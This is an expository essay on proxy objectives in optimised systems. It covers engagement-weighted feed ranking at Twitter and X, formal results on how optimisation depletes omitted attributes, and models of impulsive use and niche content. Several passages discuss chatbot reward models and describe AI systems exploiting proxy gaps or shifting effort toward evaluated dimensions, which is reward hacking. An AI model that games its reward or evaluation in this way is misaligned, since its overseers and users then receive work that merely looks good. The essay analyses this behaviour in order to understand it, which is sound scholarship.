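# Unmeasured harms in optimised systems: welfare, suffering and consent outside the proxy objective

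## What a ranking system optimises and what it measures

A recommender system is software that selects a few posts, videos, songs or products from a large stock to show a particular person, and puts them in order. Recommender systems arrange the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until July 2023). The companies that run them tune them to engagement, the collective name for behaviours a server can log, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Chatbot developers similarly tune their products to the ratings people give to answers.

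Server logs omit much of what matters about a feed or a chatbot, including welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. A server can log that someone watched videos until two in the morning, but not whether they were glad of it the next day. An average over millions of users can hide severe suffering among a few hundred of them, and a click on "agree" is poor evidence that a user understood what they were agreeing to. These harms can grow while every metric the company tracks improves.

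An *objective* is the quantity that a system's builders set it to maximise. Builders can rarely write down everything they care about, so they substitute a measurable quantity that usually goes along with it, called a *proxy objective*. An *omitted attribute* is something that matters but doesn't affect the proxy objective. If a system ranks posts by expected clicks, for example, two posts with the same expected clicks get the same score even if they differ enormously in an omitted attribute. *Optimisation pressure* is how thoroughly a system searches for higher-scoring options. Picking the best of 1,500 posts applies more of it than picking the best of ten. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a reliable guide to what it stood for.

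Omitting an attribute from the objective does not by itself cause harm. People often click on what is good for them, and when they do, a feed optimised for clicks serves them well even though its objective doesn't include their welfare.

### How a feed is built

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructed Twitter's ranker from the code the company published in March 2023. When a person opened the app, the ranker gathered roughly 1,500 tweets, about half from accounts the person followed and the rest from accounts they didn't follow. A simple statistical model thinned this pool. A large neural network then predicted how likely the person was to react in various ways to each remaining tweet.

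In April 2023 the network behind Twitter's feed predicted ten behaviours, according to an audit of the feed, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). They included liking a tweet, retweeting it, replying to it, writing a reply that the tweet's author then engages with, watching an embedded video, clicking through to a profile, lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, giving negative feedback and reporting the tweet.

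The next step turns these predictions into one number, the *ranking score*:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … 

with one term for each predicted behaviour. In the 2023 version a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. According to a copy of the settings in *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023), a reply that the author engaged with had a weight of 75 and a report a weight of −369. The last figure looks overwhelming, but it multiplies the predicted chance of a report, which is normally tiny. At one chance in a thousand it takes 0.369 off the score, about as much as a 2.7% chance of a reply adds.

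Li and Gao point out that the probability in each term is a forecast, whereas the weight is the platform's own judgment of what a reaction is worth. A company can therefore make its forecasts very accurate without learning that a weight was a bad idea. Adding the terms also makes all reactions exchangeable at fixed rates, so a post with little chance of a reply can make up the difference with a higher chance of likes.

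Finally the system sorts the candidates by score, removes what its filters forbid, mixes in advertisements and shows the result.

Suppose a platform ranks posts by a weighted sum that gives each like a weight of 1 and each comment a weight of 15, and ignores everything else. (Facebook moved its weights in this direction in 2018.) The platform must put either a pleasant post or an infuriating one at the top of someone's feed.

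| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant post | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25 |
| Infuriating post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.04 = 0.65 |

The infuriating post scores much higher, although the reader is twice as likely to like the pleasant one. It would rank first at any comment weight above about 1.7, so the result does not depend on a weight as high as 15. This can happen without anyone at the platform wanting angry readers. Anger is an omitted attribute that affects the order only because angry people write comments. If the same post drew the same comments from delighted readers, its score would still be 0.65.

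Platforms can partly defend this procedure as a measure of *revealed preference*, the economist's term for what people's choices imply about what they want. It is plausible that people want to see the posts they reply to, and recording engagement takes less effort than asking them and covers every user. But a person can reply to a post precisely because they wish they had never seen it, and the platform logs that reply like any other.

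### Choosing between versions

Platforms also choose the weights, the models and the layout of the app, largely by *randomised test*, or A/B test. Engineers assign some users at random to a new version, leave the others on the old one, and compare what the two groups did after a few days or weeks. Because chance decided who got which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Milli and colleagues say that platforms use such tests to find the rankers that best bring users back. They cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which the engagement-ranked feed led people to spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did.

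This is good evidence about cause and effect, and most social scientists would be glad to have it. But it covers only the outcomes the engineers chose to compare, and only for as long as the test ran. A two-week test will not detect a habit that takes a year to become a problem, or an effect on people who do not use the app.

The tests are also a second round of optimisation, with their own proxy objective. Suppose a team tries fifty settings of the weights and keeps the one under which users return most often. The feed is now optimised for return visits, even though the ranking score has no term for them. What a feed optimises therefore depends on how the company chooses between settings as well as on the formula.

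### What outsiders know about X's ranker

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranker, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so it is the best place to check whether this description still holds. It broadly does. The documentation for X's May 2026 release (X, 2026) describes a system that gathers posts from followed accounts and from strangers, then predicts the user's reactions with a model derived from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI. As before, it multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. It then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from strangers.

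The engineers report that they have removed every hand-built feature, meaning the signals about a post or user that people had designed. The model instead learns what is relevant to a user from that user's history of actions such as likes, replies and shares. In such a system, "relevant" means little more than "likely to draw engagement".

The May documentation lists fifteen predicted actions. Eleven are things like replying, sharing, expanding a photo or following the author. The other four are marking a post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post, and X gives negative weights to actions of this kind. These four are the closest the list comes to measuring displeasure, but they only cover people annoyed enough to tap something. One of the eleven is dwell, the time someone spends looking at a post. In 2023 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan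 counted it in Twitter's favour that the formula seemed not to use dwell, since people stare at things they would never endorse (*Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Knight First Amendment Institute). Being on the list does not mean that dwell carries much weight.

X published its then-current weights in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Business Insider analysis that puts them at about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by private message, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A reply had lost more than half of its 2023 weight. The weights have since changed again, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick), a thread by a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model. It lists a like at 0.708 in early December and "not interested" at −55.72, after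 −43.2 in August and three values in between. One person's reading of the code is weak evidence, but frequent changes fit Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which notes that Twitter kept the weights apart from the code in 2023 because engineers adjust them so often, and that the company had already updated the public file once by the time he wrote.

Published code also leaves much about a ranking system unknown. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the system backwards from the finished timeline through some 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The later release of the weights filled some of that gap, but it does not show whether X runs the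 public code or how many more people see a post when its score goes up. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that their audience grew by the same factor, because how users respond to a post affects who sees it next.

Other companies disclose less. For TikTok, Milli and colleagues could cite only a December 2021 report, which described a ranker that forecast each video's viewing time, likes and comments.

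### Ratings in place of clicks

Developers train chatbots on a proxy objective similar to the one used to rank feeds. They start with a language model that has learned to predict text, show people two answers to the same question, and record which one each person prefers. They use many of these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give any answer a number *r*, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal numbers then mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that about 88% of raters would pick A. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its answers get high numbers. Some also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that ordinary users give. Ratings correspond to clicks on a feed, and the reward model corresponds to the network that predicts engagement. Ratings have one advantage over clicks, which is that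 raters are asked for a judgment. But a rater usually judges an answer within minutes of reading it, so whether the advice turned out well for a person who followed it is mostly an omitted attribute.

### Why an attribute goes missing

An optimised system's objective sometimes leaves out something that matters because nobody thought of it. A navigation app that shortens drivers' journeys can send heavy traffic down a quiet street, and its designers may never have considered the residents, who are not its users and do not appear in its data. In other cases the designers know that something matters but cannot measure it at the scale they need. Milli and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users ten tweets from each of two versions of their feed and asked whether they wanted to see more like them. A platform cannot ask every user that about every post, and the answers would still be a poor measure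 of how a person's life is going. Sometimes the owner could include the attribute but decides against it because doing so would reduce revenue or growth, or cause a dispute with another department.

The remedy depends on why something was left out. If it was overlooked, it helps to consult the people affected, take complaints seriously and let outsiders examine the system. If it is hard to measure, the system needs either a better measure, such as regular surveys, or methods that work without one, such as fixed limits on what the system may do, less aggressive optimisation, or more control for users. These remedies do little when the system's owner has chosen to leave something out. A company that has a good measure of regret but a reason to ignore it needs a reason to act on it, which may have to come from law, competitors or public pressure. The European Union's Digital Services Act is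 partly an attempt to provide one. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the act obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, and to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user.

A published list of weights can reveal a company's choice to predict some reaction but give it zero weight. It is much less helpful for finding an attribute that nobody considered, because that attribute doesn't appear in the code.

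It can be hard to tell from outside which explanation applies. A company will find it more comfortable to say that it cannot measure a harm than that it would rather not, and one that has never run a survey can sincerely say that it cannot. Its response to being offered a workable measure is better evidence. The explanation can also change over time. The designers of the navigation app could call the harm an oversight until the residents complained, but leaving the route as it is after that would be a choice.

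## Why optimisation reduces what the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical argument that as a system gets better at its task, an attribute left out of its objective will tend to decline, even though the system ignores it, because whatever sustains the attribute could be used for the objective instead. Several later papers build on this model or dispute it.

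### The model

The model represents a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. *True utility* is a function of all the attributes and increases whenever one increases and the others stay the same. The designer gives the system a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.

The system can only reach states that keep each attribute at or above a lower bound, or floor, and stay within a limit on resources such as money, time, attention or screen space. Formally, the resource limit is a fixed ceiling on a continuous cost function that rises with every attribute. Once the cost reaches that ceiling, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another.

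The system then moves the world through reachable states until the proxy objective is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the system's route or algorithm.

Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. For the proof, suppose the process settled while an omitted attribute, say the diversity of a feed's content, was still above its lowest value. Reducing diversity slightly would free resources without changing the proxy objective, which doesn't depend on diversity. Using those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy does include would raise the proxy objective. The proxy objective was therefore not at its maximum, so the process could not have settled there.

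The proof requires only that diversity and the objective draw on the same limited resource, not that they are directly linked. Theorem 1 does not show that the final state is bad. If an omitted attribute matters very little, depleting it to gain something better may be worthwhile.

### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the interface's limited space. Revenue is easy to measure, well-being is extremely hard, and the other two are in between. The designer settles for a proxy objective made of revenue and engagement quality.

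In this example, that proxy is the unweighted sum of the two, and no attribute can fall below zero. The platform starts with something like a chronological feed, which has plenty of diversity and well-being but earns little. Every state in the table uses the whole budget of 100.

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
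| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back where it began | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy objective | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early changes are good for everyone. Because the limit applies to squares, each small gain in revenue reduces diversity by more as revenue rises. At the start, the loss in diversity is only a seventh of the gain in revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the two are equal, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) the loss is seven times the gain. The last step in the table raises the proxy objective by 1% and lowers true utility by almost 12%.

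A team that tracked only revenue and quality would see no sign of trouble. Between the second row and the last, its metric improves by 41% while true utility falls by 29%.

Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, because all four enter the sums in the same way and any pair leads to 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise report an eventual loss for every pair. A proxy of revenue alone does worse, ending with a revenue of 10 and none of the other three attributes.

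### When the damage has no limit

The loss in this example is moderate. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which optimising a proxy can push true utility down without limit. For any chosen level of true utility, the states that have at least that level and that the resource limit allows, ignoring the floors, must form a *compact* set. In a space of ordinary numbers, a compact set includes its own edge and does not run on forever in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

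If the condition holds, then for any level of true utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that fully optimising the proxy takes true utility to that level or below. Only one omitted attribute needs to have such a floor. Conversely, if compactness fails, a designer could find some proxy that avoids this result even with very low floors.

The proof extends the argument from Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among all the states with acceptable utility, one has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state frees resources to raise an included one. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than every acceptable state. If the floor is low enough to allow this change, the proxy's maximum must lie among the unacceptable states.

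The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example where compactness fails. Two features, x and y, can sum to at most 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Every such trade raises true utility, so optimising y alone is harmless even though x ends up at its floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some technical conditions, compactness follows if the utility gained per unit of resource keeps shrinking towards zero as an attribute grows. Such diminishing returns are common. For example, the tenth hour of video in a day is rarely worth as much as the first.

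### Whether the loss outweighs the gain

Neth presents the case against proxies as an argument with two premises: maximising a proxy minimises all the omitted attributes, and minimising them all is bad. It follows that maximising a proxy is bad. Theorem 1 establishes the first premise, at least within the model. Neth argues that compactness is poor support for the second premise because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

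Neth's main example has two features, which might be happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Fully optimising the proxy reduces beauty to zero and brings both happiness and true utility to about 4.25.

Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off than if nobody had optimised anything. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one is harmful and the other beneficial. Optimisation does no harm from (2, 2) because there is so little beauty to lose before it reaches zero, or as Neth puts it, "the lower bound rescues us". Compactness is too weak to guarantee harm because it implies only that the outcome would be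 terrible if some lower bound were low enough, and the actual bound may not be that low.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility can't fall below some level, the set of states with at least that much utility includes every state, however low one attribute falls. That set is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Neth shows how odd this is by using an S-shaped curve to map the utilities in the example into the range between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and optimisation from (3, 3) takes the same course and still ends in a worse state, but compactness no longer holds.

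A different model supports Neth on this point. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) limit true reward to the range from −1 to 1 and still prove that, under assumptions discussed below, a highly capable system with an imperfect proxy does catastrophically badly. A proxy can therefore fail even when there is a limit to how bad outcomes can be.

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every reachable state that maximises true utility. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that a reachable state that maximises the proxy never maximises true utility. The condition holds in the example, where the best reachable state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. Optimising happiness alone leads to a utility about 2.4 lower, whatever the starting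 state.

The *Actual Balance* condition compares the outcome with the status quo instead of the ideal. It holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every reachable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. When it holds, full optimisation must leave people worse off than they were. The condition fails from (2, 2) but holds from (3, 3), because no reachable state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

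Minimal Balance needs only the idea of a best state, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states. Neither condition depends on how far apart two states are in utility, so both are easier to accept for anyone who doubts that welfare or beauty can be measured in units.

Neth argues that Actual Balance is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so wiping out something valuable would do more harm than any measured gain could offset. That is a reasonable guess about many human institutions, but less so about a platform that was doing badly to begin with. The condition is also stricter than it needs to be, since optimisation can reduce utility even when the condition fails. In the four-attribute feed, it fails at the starting utility of 16, because a feed with no diversity can still reach 17.3 if the other three attributes are in balance. Optimisation still lowers utility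 to 14.14, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero.

Even with Neth's repair, defenders of proxies can rightly say that a proxy may improve things for a while and, from a poor enough start, leave people better off for good. The results also concern only the end of the process. Without further assumptions about the route, they don't show how soon the decline begins, and no working feed searches every possible arrangement of the world.

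### When valued things rise and fall together

The other premise, that maximising the proxy drives omitted attributes to their floors, depends on the system being able to vary each attribute separately. Real systems cannot do this freely. A recommender chooses posts, and each post affects many attributes at once. A funny video from a close friend may raise revenue, engagement quality and well-being together. The things people value are often correlated among the outcomes that are easy to reach, and the more of these things a proxy includes, the harder it is to find an action that raises all the included ones while lowering the rest.

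When engagement and welfare are correlated, selecting harder for engagement can also increase welfare. Suppose that the engagement and welfare values of posts both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. On average, the most engaging of ten random posts will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for engagement and about 0.8 above it for welfare. For the most engaging of 1,500, the figures are roughly 3.4 and 1.7.

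The result depends on the correlation persisting among the highest-scoring posts. If those posts score highly because they infuriate people, selecting them may not serve the goal, even if the proxy and the goal correlate well across the whole pool. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes four cases. In the best case, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, as in the bell-curve example. In the benign case, the correlation vanishes but the goal keeps rising. In the weak case, further optimisation no longer helps, and in the strong case, it drives the goal to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 describes something like the strong case.

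On this objection, a sufficiently capable system could raise the measured attributes while reducing the unmeasured ones, but today's systems need not have done so already. At each level of capability, a proxy would be good enough if its error stayed within some margin, and that margin would shrink as capability grew. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) similarly observes that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy. Whether optimisation turns harmful would then depend on whether proxies improve fast enough to keep up with the systems that optimise them.

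Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their baseline is the best that a system could do while knowing nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes. A proxy that carries very little information about those wishes can still beat the baseline if optimisation pressure is suitably limited. At high capability, a proxy leads to results far below the baseline unless it carries an enormous amount of information. This second result assumes that the value of one outcome is no guide to the value of another or, in a more general version, that it is a guide only within clusters of similar outcomes. Someone who thinks that all valued things tend to occur together would reject that assumption.

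Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy's closeness to true values on average does not guarantee a good outcome. In their example, a system controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings between them. Its value function matches the humans' on three settings but gives the top score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. They also prove that in a world that varies continuously, for any chosen accuracy, some proxy matches true values that closely almost everywhere but still gives its highest score to the worst state. Another of their proofs shows that optimising some proxies can end badly even when those proxies include every attribute. They note that these results establish only that such proxies exist. They regard the one in their continuous proof as unnatural, and they do not estimate how likely training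 is to produce anything like it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that the strong case is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, because the milder cases need the gap between proxy and goal to satisfy narrow conditions, and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second point seems more secure, because a developer who relies on correlation is relying on a pattern in past data, and optimisation moves the system towards states that are rare in that data. Neth adds that Theorem 1 helps to explain why correlations break, since near the resource limit the system can get more of the proxy by giving up an attribute that used to accompany it.

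### Whether there has to be a trade-off

Another objection is that the model's conclusion is built into its assumptions. If raising any attribute uses up limited resources, raising one must eventually mean lowering another, and optimisation will lower the ones the objective omits. But some improvements require no trade-off. Fixing a bug that makes an app crash, for example, can raise revenue and spare people annoyance.

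Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes effort on the other easier, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource limit, one attribute can improve without reducing another while some resources are unused, but once the resources run out, every pair of attributes competes for them.

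A related doubt concerns what the model can show about reality. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model would need to test the argument that optimising almost any goal to the extreme would kill everyone. One of their requirements is that things people value, such as happiness, are not basic ingredients of the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fails this requirement because its basic ingredients are the attributes people value. It assumes that a system can directly reduce "well-being". Claims about feeds are far more modest than claims about extinction, but the same caution applies. The model shows what follows if certain trade-offs exist, and evidence about a particular platform is needed to show that they exist there.

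This objection is compatible with the theorems. Defenders of the model have to accept that some changes improve the metric without reducing anything else, but they can reply that such changes run out. Competent engineers fix crashes early, for example. After the easy gains are gone, further improvements in the metric are increasingly likely to come from reducing something else. Some of the resources involved are plainly finite, so an hour spent on an app at midnight takes an hour away from sleep.

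Complements also offer less protection than they seem to. If miserable users leave, a system that optimises revenue will keep well-being high enough to stop them leaving. Well-being then no longer ends up at the floor in Theorem 1, but the level that maximises revenue may still be far below the level that suits users.

Optimisation has a milder effect in a model with milder assumptions. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a result that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 about agents who shift their effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. In the model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and an evaluation covers only some of them. The system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what its designer wants, so the unmeasured dimensions keep some weight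 but still get too little effort. If the first bit of effort is productive enough, the system doesn't abandon any dimension altogether. This is probably closer to how an ordinary chatbot or feed behaves than a system that reduces every omitted attribute to its minimum.

### How far there is to fall

How low an omitted attribute can fall matters a great deal when that attribute is a particular person's well-being. Neth's framework allows this case, since a feature can be one individual's well-being. When content diversity is at its lowest, everyone sees much the same thing, which is fairly tolerable, but a person's life can get much worse than that.

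In this version of the example with the limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, y is one person's well-being, and negative values mean a life that contains more bad than good. The proxy is still x, and the only change is how low y can go.

| Floor for y | Proxy objective at its maximum | True utility there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 lets the proxy objective rise by less than 0.08 but reduces this person's well-being by 100 units. Even the fortunate starting point at (2, 2) is unsafe once the floor is about a quarter of a unit below zero. The size of the harm is unrelated to the proxy's gain because the person's well-being has no weight in the proxy.

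The small size of the gain also offers some protection, because a system that searches only roughly will not reliably find the last 0.08. An exact maximiser will take it, whatever the effect on things the objective leaves out. A feed also controls only part of a user's life, and friends, doctors and the option of deleting the app all help protect the user from the worst outcomes. Neth accepts that this lack of control might prevent proxy failure, but thinks it unwise to count on it.

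Under Actual Balance, full optimisation does harm whenever the worst reachable condition for someone is bad enough that no gain in the measured quantities would make up for it. This holds whether or not suffering can be infinitely bad. Most people would say that a condition that includes self-harm or death is bad enough. The model's resource limit caps how much good the measured attributes can do, but nothing in the proxy prevents the person from reaching that worst condition. The remedies in both papers, such as leaving omitted attributes untouched, revising the proxy or stopping when things get worse, are ways of stopping the decline before the person reaches it.

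## Welfare and how well engagement tracks it

The resource model shows what happens to users' welfare if it competes with engagement. Whether the two compete on real platforms is a factual question whose answer depends partly on what welfare is.

### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, health is plausibly part of welfare but not all of it. Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) drew a now-standard distinction between three kinds of theory. On hedonist theories, a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. On desire theories, it goes better the more the person gets what they want. On objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge or developing one's abilities. Other things, such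 as being deceived or manipulated, are bad for people even if they don't mind.

Suppose a woman opens a video app at 9 p.m., meaning to watch for ten minutes before phoning her sister, and closes it at midnight without calling. The videos were mildly funny, and each one made her want to see the next. One left her with a false belief about a medicine, and she never learns that it is false.

A hedonist would weigh three hours of mild amusement against tomorrow's tiredness and the pleasure she would have had from the call she missed, and might well conclude that the evening went fine. An objective list theorist would probably call it a poor evening, because she lost time with her sister and was deceived. Desire theorists could disagree among themselves, because she wanted each next video and got it, perhaps two hundred times, but had also wanted a different kind of evening.

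Parfit's treatment of this last conflict is the part of his discussion most useful for understanding feeds. He imagines an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Someone who takes it wakes every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which is always available. If welfare were the sum of all satisfied desires, weighted by strength, then making a person an addict would benefit them, which Parfit finds implausible. He prefers to count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global desire is to not be addicted, and the woman's is to have spent the evening differently. An engagement log is much closer to a count of her momentary, or *local*, desires.

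Parfit rejects the seemingly simpler approach of ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have. Someone in great pain wants the pain to stop and would much rather not have that desire, but it plainly matters whether the pain stops.

He also gives a reason to be cautious about asking people the next morning whether they regret how they spent their time. Someone who stays at home to read *King Lear* may never regret it, but might never have regretted going to a party instead. If a lack of regret showed that an option was better, each option would be better than the other. The comparison has to include how glad the person would have been of the alternative, but a platform can only survey people about the evening they actually had.

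### The case for engagement

On a desire theory, engagement is plausible evidence of welfare. People open an app because they want to, and they can close it or switch to a rival whenever they like. They know more about their own tastes than the company's engineers do. They also give up time to watch a video but almost nothing to answer a survey question, and they may tell a researcher that they want documentaries because it sounds better than admitting they want reality television.

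Many computer scientists, including some who have worked on the systems, doubt that this settles the matter. Milli, Belli and Hardt, one of whom was a Twitter employee, warned in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) that the gap between engagement and anything worth optimising for could be large. Knowing how such a gap could arise among people who are free to leave helps in judging its size.

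### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. Because it cannot observe happiness, it maximises session length. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

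The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's own. Four numbers describe what happens as the user works through a stream of posts or videos:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it remains interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise have done in the time one item takes.
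- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- *p* is the probability that an item triggers an impulse to take the next one. They call this moreishness, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average and yields a net gain of v − W on each. Then it has had enough. But the impulsive self reacts faster, so the user can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W in wasted time. Adding the phases together gives

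net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the net value is positive. In the example below, v is 2 and W is 1 throughout.

| | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Content that holds real interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
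| Slightly moreish content | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish content | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Still more moreish content | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The platform logs the length of each session but not its net value to the user. Sessions of 20 and 19 items look almost the same in the logs, although one has twenty times the net value of the other.

In the last row the user has quit. If the platform can vary only moreishness, engagement rises steadily with it and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey". They prove that engagement peaks exactly where the user's net value reaches zero, because as long as the user gains anything from visiting, slightly more moreish content will lengthen sessions without driving the user away.

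This weakens the argument that people are protected because they can leave if dissatisfied. In the model, the option of leaving guarantees that users do at least as well as they would elsewhere, but it does not protect any benefit above that minimum.

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be better. Suppose that v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.90. Raising p from zero to about 0.68 lengthens sessions from 10 items to 12 and increases the net value from 10 to 14.7. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but the net value falls, reaching zero by the time sessions are more than 29 items long.

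Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the content that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than the best content available only if it is more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value per item. A ten-part instructional series that could have been one short video is an example of the second case, and it doesn't involve impulse.

Conversely, maximising engagement is nearly ideal for users if all available content is about equally valuable and none is very moreish. If p never exceeds *a*, and every item type's value is within *b* of a common value v₀, users lose at most 2b times the session length under the best content, plus a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a). If every item type has value 2 and p never exceeds 0.05, this bound is about 0.1. If p can reach 0.9, the bound rises to 18, which is too large to guarantee a near-ideal result.

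A platform could use surveys to find out which situation it is in. If people report getting less out of their longest sessions, moreishness is probably high. The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, and subtract that from how long they stayed to estimate the overrun directly. Reducing the overrun to zero would be a poor goal, though, because someone who never opens the app also has no overrun.

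The model is a proof of possibility and contains no data. It also defines welfare by what the reflective self values, much as Parfit favours global desires, and a hedonist might object that an impulsive pleasure is still a pleasure. Perhaps its most optimistic assumption is that users correctly foresee what a visit will be worth to them, so nobody in the model is worse off on average for having the app. If real people turn out to be happier without one, part of the explanation must lie outside the model, such as poor forecasting or the disadvantage of being the only one of one's friends to leave.

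### Counting choices without weighing them

Engagement can also mislead when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at each visit. The user takes whichever they would enjoy more, or neither. Popular items have a moderate value for everyone, say 1. Niche items have a value of −1 for most people and a very high value for a few, with an average of zero. Each choice also includes some random variation in taste. The platform doesn't know in advance which users value niche items highly, and it records one unit of engagement whenever someone takes an item, however much they enjoy it.

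If the platform shows only popular items, users take one on about 84% of visits. Finding a niche fan can therefore raise that person's engagement by at most 16 percentage points, while showing niche items to other users lowers theirs. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item, so the platform never finds the fans.

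Their alternative first shows every user one item of each kind, then stops showing niche items to users whose choices suggest they are not fans. If a platform gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' total utility by 53%. If it counts only the current visit, engagement falls by 10.6% and total utility rises by 29%.

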